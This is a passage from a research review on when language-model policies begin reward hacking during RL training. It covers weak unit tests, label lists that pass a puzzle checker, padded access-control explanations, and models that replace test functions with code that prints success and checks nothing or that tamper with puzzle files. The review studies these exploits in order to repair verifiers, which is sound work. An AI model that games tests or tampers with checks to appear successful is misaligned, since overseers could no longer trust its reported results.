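Exploitation seems to have started late in these studies mainly because the loopholes were rare. The formula for onset does not include how well the policy has learned the task, yet it predicted onset to within a factor of two in all six two-string runs. Frequency also appeared to matter when the judge and the task stayed the same. With the four judges in Lyu and colleagues' main tests, none of the 112 combinations of run and string led to exploitation at the 0.3% dose, while 2 of 112 did at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because a run rarely has more than one or two exploits.

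Without seeding, all 14 families together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even with a judge that accepted everything. Extending the formula far beyond its data would put the onset after roughly 11,000 steps. By then the policy would have had plenty of time to learn the task, but only because it hardly ever sampled the exploit. An onset at step 450, as in Huang and colleagues' run, corresponds to an exposure of about 0.6. That estimate is rough because their policy was larger and their training settings differed.

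Skill has some influence on the timing. Lyu and colleagues trained on a pool of hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a pool of easier ones, which it solved five to seven times. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on the hard pool, although judges accepted nonsense answers equally often on both. Vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easier ones, so an accepted exploit earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

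Learning the task can also close a loophole, as it probably did for the "python" trigger that worked only half the time. Once more than 13% of responses to a problem pass, training makes a brace that passes 13% of the time less likely. This may explain the survival of Huang and colleagues' original judge better than a weak policy does. A brace that passes 63% of the time keeps its advantage on any problem where fewer than 63% of responses pass, but that advantage shrinks as the policy improves, so improvement alone would not have made the exploit more attractive at iteration 450.

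None of these studies shows that policies learn a task first because it is easier than the exploit. A fair test would start with a policy that produces correct answers and false positives about equally often. The closest example so far is the robot-arm experiment, where successes and wrong-drawer attempts started at similar rates and increased together.

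## Program checkers that test too little

A language-model judge can misread a response, but a program that checks responses applies its code the same way every time. Its false positives come from requirements that nobody wrote into the code. The policies in the experiments below cannot alter the checker, unlike those in some of the coding environments covered in the next section, so they can exploit it only with a response that meets the written requirements but fails an unwritten one. Researchers have tracked this kind of exploitation in unit tests, logic puzzles and explanations of access-control decisions, and its timing differed among the three.

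### Unit tests with gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of tests for the same programming tasks. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more. Zhang trained some policies on the original tests and others on the extra tests alone, using the same 250 tasks, seeds and settings. Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO with eight responses per task and no KL penalty, and Zhang used five seeds for each set of tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the design with small models from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

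A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. True reward is the pass rate on the extra tests for 292 held-out problems. Before training, Zhang registered the design and a criterion for calling the weak tests harmless. Policies trained on them had to finish less than 1.5 percentage points behind the others, with 95% confidence.

During training on the original tests, 50.0% of Qwen's responses passed both the original and the extra tests, and another 8.8% passed only the original ones. During training on the extra tests, 50.4% of responses passed. The weak tests therefore inflated verifier reward by 8.37 points, essentially all of it from false positives. On held-out problems the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, which met the registered criterion.

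False positives made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change that Zhang could not distinguish from zero. The share was already 15.3% in samples from the untrained model. True reward rose with either set of tests, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a similar benchmark, HumanEval+.

Training added only about two points across all the held-out problems, so a true gap of 0.75 would be more than a third of the improvement. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but the loss could still be large relative to the gain from training.

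The extra tests also have faults. For a task about the longest run of capital letters, the reference solution has a bug, so the expected answers are wrong in 48 of the 102 extra tests. Zhang had planned to check a sample of false positives by hand, but 8 of 24 verdicts in the first sample depended on faults in the tests, and closer examination overturned 6 of 20 verdicts in a second sample. Both samples failed before Zhang had seen any outcomes. Zhang then reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs, which puts the hack share near 7% instead of 15%. The trend over training was just as flat when Zhang counted only the confirmed errors.

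| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in false positives as a share of accepted programs | Flat | Slight fall | Flat |
| False positives confirmed as wrong programs (%) | 47.6 | 45.4 | 62.8 |
| Correlation between a task's false-positive share before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Groups with a passing program in which every passing program was a false positive (%) | 11.9 | 13.7 | 13.9 |

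The Llama figure for confirmed errors had the least thorough review, so it does not show that the weak tests harmed that model most.

### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Training can reward wrong programs in two ways. It can select errors the model already makes, by raising the probability of every program the checker accepts, right or wrong. Or the policy can learn to exploit the checker, shifting towards false positives until they make up a larger share of accepted programs. Zhang argues that only selection happened here.

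The distribution of the errors across tasks supports this. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce false positives. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 45.9% of accepted programs on tasks that had shown any before training, and 2.1% on the rest.

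Zhang also checked whether the errors predated training. For 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, Zhang identified the characteristic wrong output and drew new programs from the three untrained models. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among the new programs that passed only the original tests as it was after training. Other ways of combining the three models gave counts of 7 or 10 tasks. The audit had found that the extra tests, not the programs, were wrong on two of the 11 tasks. Excluding those two gives 8 of 9.

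This control shows that the kinds of error predated training, but not that training left their frequency unchanged. The evidence for that is that the share of false positives stayed flat. The policy also did not settle on particular wrong programs. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. In the two families whose final checkpoints Zhang had kept, training did not raise the probability of false positives detectably more than it raised the probability of correct programs of similar length.

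The updates did reinforce wrong programs. In about one in eight of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. The lack of growth may partly reflect how seldom each task came up. Zhang's totals imply about 16 responses, or two tasks, per step, so a 400-step run visited each of the 250 tasks only about three times. An error that passed the checker on one task therefore had only about three chances to be reinforced on that task.

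To test whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang ran 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each set of tests. Zhang had registered a rise in the share of groups whose only passing programs were false positives as the sign of growth, along with two supporting checks. None of the three conditions held, and correct programs became steadily more common. With the DeepSeek runs, Zhang could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less sensitive, and a rise of four points over the whole run would probably have gone undetected. Each task came up only about six times even in 800 steps, and Zhang did not extend the Qwen runs.

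Weak tests may do more harm on harder problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 programming-contest problems, once with tests from the existing TACO dataset and once with stronger tests of its own. The best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run was then tested on 105 new problems. The model was 38.5% correct before training, 37.0% after training with the TACO tests, and 39.4% after training with the stronger ones. The share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with the TACO tests and to 64.8% with the stronger ones.

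These are single runs on a small test set, and false positives may not explain the difference. When He and colleagues checked programs from another model, the TACO tests rejected 21% of correct programs, while the stronger tests rejected 8%. But on the hardest problems, only 18% of the programs that passed the TACO tests were correct. Many wrong programs were too slow for large inputs. Slow, brute-force solutions can pass weak tests on many problems, so a policy has more opportunity to learn to write them than to learn an error specific to one task. Final scores alone cannot show whether the policy learned this strategy.

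### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker with the same gap on every problem. Each logic puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a general rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether an answer gives every train the right label, so it also accepts the list "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

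Helff and colleagues detect such answers with what they call isomorphic verification. They rename every train and car, leave colours and other attributes unchanged, and apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because the train names in it no longer appear in the puzzle.

The check also catches lists written as rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered, in effect, that a train goes east if it contains any of several cars, which it identified by name. A list that identified each train by its attributes would still pass after the renaming, so the check could still overstate true reward.

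Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps with each checker. With the label-only checker, verifier reward and the isomorphic score moved together until about step 250. Verifier reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a reward scale that went up to 10. With the isomorphic check as the training reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

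This is one of the clearer cases of skill coming first, although it rests on one run per checker and the onset could vary between seeds. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, false negatives could have hidden a judge's false positives in the average reward, but that cannot happen here because a general rule that passes on the renamed puzzle also passes on the original. A gap near zero therefore means the policy was getting very little reward from lists. The first half of the run fits the low-share claim.

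It is less clear whether skill had stopped improving by step 250. The policy may have learned all the rules it could, or it may have switched to writing lists before it finished learning them. True reward would level off without falling if the policy mostly wrote lists for puzzles it could not solve anyway. Released models do tend to use lists on hard puzzles. Across the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half, though one model, GPT-5 nano, produced nearly three quarters of the lists.

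The late onset probably reflects how rarely the policy wrote lists at first. In 1,000 puzzles, the released 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 produced none. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model with more reinforcement learning, produced 13. Helff and colleagues infer from this that models learn the shortcut with longer training, but 13 answers are weak evidence. The released 7-billion-parameter model solved 1% or fewer of the puzzles in the harder half. On such puzzles, the first list in a group would often be the only answer to pass, and would get the largest possible advantage.

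### Padded explanations

In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control experiment, the policy had no rare shortcut to discover. The model received a set of access rules, a request and the decision to allow or block it, and had to explain the decision. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the data's destination. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can compute the decision for every combination and work out which features mattered.

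A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it would do. A decision can have several such reasons. The true reward compares them with the features an explanation cites:

precision = cited features that belong to any minimal reason / all cited features

recall = the largest fraction of a single minimal reason that the explanation cites

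true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The flawed verifier measures only how far the cited features guarantee the decision, so citing all ten features always earns full marks. The padded response described earlier cited eight features, three of which mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the flawed verifier gave it 1.00.

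Arunkumar and colleagues trained for 150 steps from a starting true reward of 0.731. The recall-only verifier in the table drops precision from the formula, so it also doesn't penalize padding. The number of features cited is an average over the first and last 20 steps.

| Training reward | Final true reward | Steps with no update | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first seed | 0.838 | 11 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
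| Exact, second seed | 0.905 | 24 | 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency, first seed | 0.667 | 68 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Sufficiency, second seed | 0.639 | 51 | 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 → 4.6 |

The gap between the sufficiency verifier's score and true reward widened from the first steps of training, and padding was visible within the first third. The exact-reward runs show that plenty of the task was still left to learn.

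True reward may have risen briefly before it fell. Evaluations during training ran every 25 steps and covered only eight requests, so they could have missed a small peak. But the policy did not learn most of the task before it started padding. Early in training it already cited five or six features on average, more than most decisions needed. Some responses in a group would have cited more features than others, and the verifier could score those higher from the start.

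The decision-only verifier produced very few updates, but the policy may still be unstable. In a second implementation of the experiment, runs with this verifier finished below the exact-reward run, by 0.019 with one seed and 0.094 with another. The 0.094 gap was as large as the one from padding.

Padding did less damage in the second implementation. Across ten runs, policies trained on the sufficiency verifier finished 0.017 to 0.096 below those trained on the exact reward, compared with 0.218 in the original. The gap was smallest for Phi-3.5-mini, the weakest starting model, but rose to 0.087 when that model had more supervised training beforehand. When Arunkumar and colleagues instead doubled the length of reinforcement learning for the weak version, its padding grew, but they still found no measurable damage.

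They conclude that a policy needs some competence before the exploit does harm. But they measure harm against a policy trained on the exact reward, and the weak model also gained less from that reward. It may have padded its explanations just as readily but had less skill to lose. Either way, measurable harm can appear later than the exploitation that causes it.

### Scattered errors and reusable shortcuts

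Zhang's false positives were common from the start, but each was useful on only one task. The list of train labels worked on every puzzle, but the policy probably wrote it very rarely at first. Padding was both common and reusable, and it spread almost immediately.

This fits the earlier prediction that the timing of hacking depends on how often the starting policy produces a false positive and on how many prompts reward it. But frequency alone is not enough to predict the timing. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily make hacking start earlier, and that a policy that rarely hacks at first can still find an exploit and amplify it quickly.

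A reusable shortcut can also carry over to prompts unlike those in training. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access-control policies with unfamiliar features. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. The formula penalized padding only lightly on these requests, so this model had the highest combined score of any they tested, 0.779, and anyone who looked only at that score would have chosen it.

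The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training lengths, so they do not show whether reuse caused the different outcomes. Li and colleagues varied reuse directly in a small model, and found that training tended to suppress wrong answers accepted on few prompts and amplify those accepted on most. They suggest that Zhang's errors resemble those accepted on few prompts, but they have not tested this, and Zhang's errors mostly persisted instead of disappearing.

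The two kinds of error need different repairs. One change to the checker, renaming the trains, removed the reward for lists on every puzzle. The errors in Zhang's study require better tests for each affected task, though repairing 18 of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the errors.

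## Coding tasks where the model can rewrite the tests

A policy that can replace the tests for its own code can use the same exploit on every problem. If the starting model already replaces tests often, exploitation could begin before the policy has learned much of the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang studied two such models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained both with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode.

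Each response earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. A response could define its own version of the test function, which replaced the real one, but the policy received no instruction to do this. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems at every step.

### Failure, retreat and return

At first, both models often replaced the test function. Between about steps 10 and 25 they tried to solve the problems, with little success, and then went back to replacing the function. The early replacements mostly failed because they contained checks that the response's own solution did not pass. The later ones printed a message and checked nothing, and these responses soon dominated training. This pattern held for both models with all five random seeds, so a low rate of test replacement at step 15 did not mean that the behavior had ended.

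Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but it may have been ordinary test-writing. Programmers often add tests to their code, and any test function with the right name replaced the real one. In one example from step 5, Phi wrote three checks, one of them with the wrong expected answer, followed by a line that printed a success message. The response earned only 0.5. A correct solution with a faulty check would also have failed, so the training updates would have discouraged writing such functions whether or not they were attempts to cheat.

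The table compares these policies with others trained on the same problems without access to the tests. During evaluation, the policies could replace the test function for the exploitation column but not for the two accuracy columns. HumanEval is a set of simpler programming problems.

| Model | Could replace tests in training | Responses that exploited the tests (%) | LeetCode accuracy (%) | HumanEval accuracy (%) |
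|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | No | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 |
| Phi | Yes | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama | No | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |
| Llama | Yes | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |

Successful test rewriting became the dominant behavior an eighth of the way through training, when few responses were correct. The policies had probably not made most of their possible gain by then, which counts against both the low-share claim and the saturation claim. The low LeetCode scores at the end could reflect lost ability, ability they never gained, or a habit of printing success instead of solving the problem. Accuracy fell much less on HumanEval, so the policies could still write working code.

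### Fewer rewarded solutions, earlier exploitation

Wu and Tang argue that models go back to rewriting the tests because they get too little reward for correct solutions. To test this, they first trained both models on easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. This fits their explanation, but easier problems also differ from hard ones in other ways, such as the length of the code they require.

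A second experiment capped the number of correct responses that counted towards each training update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. In both models, the lower the cap, the shorter the solving phase and the sooner successful rewriting began.

Training time alone cannot explain this result. Runs with different caps start from the same model and sample the same number of responses per step. If the policy only needed a certain number of steps to find the exploit, the cap would have made no difference.

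Correct solutions weaken the reinforcement of the exploit because a passing response's advantage shrinks as more of its group passes. If all 16 responses to a problem compile but only one passes, by replacing the tests, its advantage is +3.87. If eight of the others are correct, the exploit's advantage falls to +0.88. Each of the eight correct solutions gets the same advantage, so the policy learns more from solving the problem than from replacing the tests.

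A cap directly removes some of this competition. It also makes the policy learn the task more slowly, so fewer correct solutions compete with the exploit later. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but both depend on how much reward the policy gets from correct solutions. Time still matters because the policy has to sample a working exploit before training can reinforce it.

### Did solving attempts teach the exploit?

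Wu and Tang suggest that the solving phase improved the policy's understanding of what counts as a passing response, and so led it to a better exploit. Their evidence is that replacement tests contained real checks before the solving phase and none after it.

Selection is a simpler explanation. A function that only prints a message always passes, but one with real checks passes only if the solution satisfies them. Once a few responses leave out the checks, training reinforces those responses. Phi's response from step 5 already ended with the success message, so deleting its three checks would have turned it into a working exploit.

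In the cap experiment, rewriting succeeded sooner when the solving phase was shorter. This also counts against the suggestion that the policy needed practice at solving problems to improve its exploit, since less practice should have delayed successful rewriting. Counting the functions without checks in the first 10 steps would be a more direct test, since even a few would mean the policy could already produce the exploit before the solving phase.

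### Examples of cheating before training

In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, the policy has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of several given numbers once and equals a target. It returns one file with the puzzle and its solution and another with the code that checks the solution, so it can pass by changing the numbers, the target or the check. True reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

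Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They kept every solution that passed the puzzle's own check, as developers often do. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files.

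After this fine-tuning, all six models still almost never exploited the check. During reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to exploit it within 100 steps and at their peak did so in 80% to 90% of responses. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Two of the eight models had exploited the tests earlier, and this time two of the six that had resisted did so as well. The tampered solutions appear to have caused this change, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated both stages of training with that model, exploitation stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78.

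They also varied the proportion of tampered solutions in a fixed set of 2,000, using three models of about 3 billion parameters. Exploitation began later when 5% of the solutions were tampered with than when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% exploitation at all three proportions. The two Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% exploitation with the lowest proportion, and at 45% to 52% with the higher ones.

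The result for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is surprising because the same model had reached about 60% exploitation without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 tampered solutions and 1,900 correct ones seems to have made it less prone to exploitation. The correct examples may have raised its success rate enough to compete with the exploit, as Wu and Tang's results would predict. However, Khalifa and colleagues did not control this comparison, and the two training procedures differed in other ways.

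### What happened to true reward

When exploitation began, true reward levelled off in the two models that learned to exploit the check without examples and fell in the two that had seen tampered solutions. The run without those solutions shows that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could have kept improving, so it began exploiting the check before its skill reached a limit.

The type of exploit may explain part of this difference. Khalifa and colleagues examined one model from each pair. Every exploit by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to match an expression the policy had already worked out, which still took some arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the check, as the tampered solutions had, and this took no arithmetic. The keywords in Egashira and colleagues' experiments differed in a similar way, since "python" displaced correct working and "Certainly" left room for it.

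### LeetCode runs that improved first

Wong, Engels and Nanda used nearly the same LeetCode task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, but their policy improved before exploitation became dominant. They trained Qwen3-4B in ten runs of 400 steps each, with the same rewards as Wu and Tang. The untrained model replaced the test function in fewer than one response in a thousand, so these runs had no early wave of failed attempts.

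Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once false positives outnumber correct responses, and all ten runs reached that point. In their earlier runs on this task, reaching it took about 80 to 100 steps every time. The policy started at 20% correct on the training problems and was solving about 35% on average when exploitation began, so true reward had risen substantially first.

This supports the rise-and-fall claim, but the other two claims are harder to judge. By the time false positives outnumber correct responses, the hack share is already above 50%, and the average solve rate at that point does not show how low the hack share was while the policy was improving. The policy's skill had probably not reached its limit either. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B, which ended at 11.5% on their LeetCode test but reached 20.1% when they reduced the reward for responses whose internal activations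 resembled shortcut-taking.

A solve rate of 35% offers limited protection against a reliable exploit. At that rate, the average reward for trying to solve a problem is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 if the code compiles, while the reward for successfully replacing the tests is 3.5. Raising the solve rate to 49% raises the average only to 1.97. A higher solve rate narrows the gap and slows the exploit's spread, but the policy would have to solve nearly every problem to eliminate the gap.

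### Easier problems and harder endings

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on three sets of 992 problems, which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without monitoring, exploitation took over in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. It began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

The difference in timing is statistically clear, but the difference in how many runs were affected is less certain. With ten runs per set, a gap at least as large as ten to six would arise by chance about 9% of the time if difficulty had no effect. The easiest set also contains more problems that the model always solves. Groups with no failures produce no update, so the policy may have changed more slowly on this set. If so, exploitation should have caught up with more training, but extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference,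 which again suggests that training time is not the main cause.

Deng and colleagues found an apparent exception. When they ran the same task with problems in different orders, exploitation began earlier with the easy problems first than with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with the exploit. If so, exploitation depends on how many correct solutions the policy is currently producing, and early practice on easy problems does not give lasting protection.

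Ordering can have a large effect on when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues used a simulator of training to choose four orders that they expected to delay exploitation. In real runs, widespread exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four baseline orders. Accuracy before that point was only 4.7% higher in relative terms, so nearly twice as much training added little skill. The policy may already have made most of its easy gains by the time exploitation began under the baseline orders.

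These onsets are not directly comparable with those of Wong and colleagues, because Deng and colleagues also count a response as a hack if it solves the problem but includes a test function weaker than the real one. The share of responses counted as hacks can therefore reach half while some of those responses are still correct.

Sampling more responses to each problem also made exploitation start earlier, as Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula would predict. When exploitation starts therefore depends on how soon the policy finds a working exploit and how many correct solutions compete with it afterwards.

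### Late exploitation without much learning

Earlier exposure to exploits can make them easier for a model to find, but the model does not always start using them immediately. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 ordinary solutions and 3,000 that exploited tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 160 steps on software repositories with flawed checks. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, none of its 960 responses to held-out tasks was an exploit.

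In the run with no countermeasures, exploitation remained rare for about 50 steps and passed the onset threshold at step 72. By the end, 83% of responses to held-out tasks were exploits. The policy solved 9.1% of those tasks before training and 9.5% afterwards. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 24.2% to 21.7%, so any skill the policy gained before onset did not last.

Wong and colleagues' policy also began as Qwen3-4B, and exploitation took over at a similar step, but only after the policy had clearly improved at the task. The two experiments used different problems and training settings, so earlier exposure may not explain the difference. But they show that the step at which exploitation begins is a poor measure of how much the policy has learned.

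Wu and Tang tried to limit the role of exposure by choosing models released before RLVR became a routine part of training. Exploitation still took over at about step 25, so a policy can find the exploit without such training. Exposure also does not make exploitation inevitable, since Llama-3.1-8B continued to solve puzzles after seeing the same tampered solutions as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Difficult tasks can also expose a policy to examples of tampering. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it could not find a solution. The filter kept these responses because they passed the check, and removed responses that failed it. Tampered solutions could therefore make up much more than 1.2% of the remaining examples for the hardest puzzles, where the new policy would earn the least reward from correct solutions.

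## Small models and equations: what sets the order

The experiments so far suggest that exploitation starts sooner when the starting model already produces the false positive, when the verifier accepts it on many prompts, and when correct responses earn the policy little reward. Equations and very small models can isolate these factors, though they leave out much of what happens in a language model.

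### A baseline in which neither comes first

Suppose training finds the policy that maximizes verifier reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy has a known form:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the response's reward, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. All accepted responses have r = 1, so their relative odds and the prompt's hack share are the same as in the starting model. This is also true after every step of a multiplicative update, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward and then rescales.

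Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, gives a false positive 2% of the time and otherwise fails. If training multiplies the weight of accepted responses by 20 relative to rejected ones, the policy becomes correct 61% of the time and gives the false positive 12% of the time. False positives make up one sixth of accepted responses both before and after training.

If the verifier accepts every correct response, this kind of training cannot lower true reward on any prompt, because acceptance rises while the fraction of accepted responses that are correct stays constant. The collapses in earlier experiments therefore need another explanation.

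In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues use this result as a baseline and measure how far other kinds of training depart from it. The drift in the pooled hack share described earlier occurs even under the baseline. As acceptance approaches 100% on every prompt, the pooled share changes by

−Cov(a, q) / mean(a)

where a and q are each prompt's acceptance and hack share at the start. It therefore rises if prompts with low acceptance have high hack shares.

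### The likelier answer pulls ahead

Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, do not preserve the odds between accepted responses, because they push harder on responses that the policy produces more often. If the policy has a separate score for every response, which it converts into a probability, two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂ follow

rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

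where V is the prompt's pass rate. The likelier response gains on the other, and the effect fades as V approaches 1.

This small correction can change the outcome a lot. If the correct answer, the false positive and the failure in the example above are one response each, the hack share falls from 17% to about 1% by the time 99% of responses pass. With the starting figures reversed, at 2% correct and 10% false positive, it rises from 83% to 99%.

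In both cases, the accepted response that starts out more likely stays more likely, so this effect alone can't make a policy learn the task and then switch to an exploit on the same prompt. But the policy can still learn a rare false positive on prompts it almost never solves, because the correct answer may be even rarer.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters to multiply pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. Every response was one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99, so they could compute each one's exact probability instead of sampling. They first used supervised training to produce a model that solved some problems most of the time and others almost never. This model also tended slightly to give certain wrong answers. It was 44.1% correct, with a hack share of 0.128.

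The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The accepted wrong answer ranged from each problem having its own to all 64 problems having the same one. At both extremes, the verifier accepted 1 of the 99 possible wrong answers to each problem, so its measured false-positive rate would not distinguish them.

After 400 steps, the hack share averaged 0.025 over ten seeds when each accepted wrong answer worked on one prompt, and 0.160 when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. Mean accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The second hack share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across seeds, and without the highest run it would average about 0.11, below the starting value. These runs therefore show that training suppresses a wrong answer less when it is accepted on every prompt, but they are weak evidence that training amplifies such an answer. The evidence for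 amplification comes from other training settings.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared a wrong answer and how many wrong answers the verifier accepted on each prompt, both over an eightfold range. The first accounted for 43% of the variation in how training changed the odds of a false positive, and the second for 12%. Repeating the main experiment with only 16 problems gave similar results when the verifier accepted the wrong answer on the same fraction of prompts, so that fraction seems to matter more than the number of prompts.

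### How one prompt affects another

The fraction matters because all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes the answer 37 more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. For a wrong answer h, the update on another prompt changes h's log-probability by an amount proportional to

coupling × π(h) × (r − V)

Coupling measures how strongly raising the probability of h on another prompt raises it on this one. For that other prompt, π(h) is the probability of h, r is 1 if the prompt accepts h and 0 if it rejects it, and V is the pass rate. Prompts that accept h raise its probability in proportion to 1 − V, and prompts that reject h lower it in proportion to V. These effects partly cancel, much as correctly labelled images cancel the effect of random wrong labels in a classifier.

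To check that shared weights caused the difference, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the starting transformer on each problem. The hack share then hardly depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. When all of them did, the hack share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%. Compared with separate copies, sharing weights reduced the typical odds of a false positive against the correct answer by a factor of about 2.7 when one prompt accepted the wrong answer, and raised them about eightfold when every prompt did.

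If h is equally likely on every prompt, the coupling is the same between all of them and the pass rate is uniform, the pushes from all the prompts add up to something proportional to

u − V

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept h. A wrong answer accepted on 16 of 64 prompts has u = 0.25. When 20% of responses pass, the 16 accepting prompts contribute 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 and the 48 rejecting prompts contribute −48 × 0.2 = −9.6, so h becomes more common. When half of all responses pass, the contributions are 8 and −24, so it becomes rarer.

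The threshold rises with the pass rate, so training can amplify a false positive early and suppress it later, which is the reverse of learning the task before the exploit. An exploit that the verifier accepts on every prompt has u = 1, so the pass rate never exceeds u and this mechanism favours the exploit throughout training.

The threshold is only a rough guide because it describes the effect of the same wrong answer on different prompts, and other effects of shared weights were about as large. When Li and colleagues used measured couplings and probabilities, the predicted direction matched the exact effect of other prompts in 93% of averages over a condition and training step, but in only 70% of checks on individual prompts. The simplified formula, which assumes the couplings and probabilities are equal, was right on 53% of individual prompts, about the same as chance.

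The raw fraction u can also mislead because each prompt counts in proportion to how often the model gives the wrong answer on it. In the main experiment, a wrong answer accepted on one prompt had a probability of about 3.3% on that prompt and 0.5% on each of the others. That prompt therefore accounted for about 9% of the answer's total probability, although it was only 1.6% of the prompts.

Li and colleagues separated this from the verifier's choice of prompts by starting every condition from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often across prompts. The gradual trend then became a step. Training suppressed the wrong answer when the verifier accepted it on any tested fraction of prompts below 100%, including 50%, and amplified it only at 100%, with a higher learning rate.

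This changes which verifier errors a developer should repair first. Another test compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 prompts, and the other removed 64 wrong answers that it accepted on one prompt each. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and at a higher learning rate the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

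### Larger steps can reverse the result

Whether the hack share rises or falls depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The table shows the average change in the hack share from the starting model, in percentage points. The GRPO runs used groups of eight sampled answers and Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Training method | Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Wrong answer accepted on every prompt |
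|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
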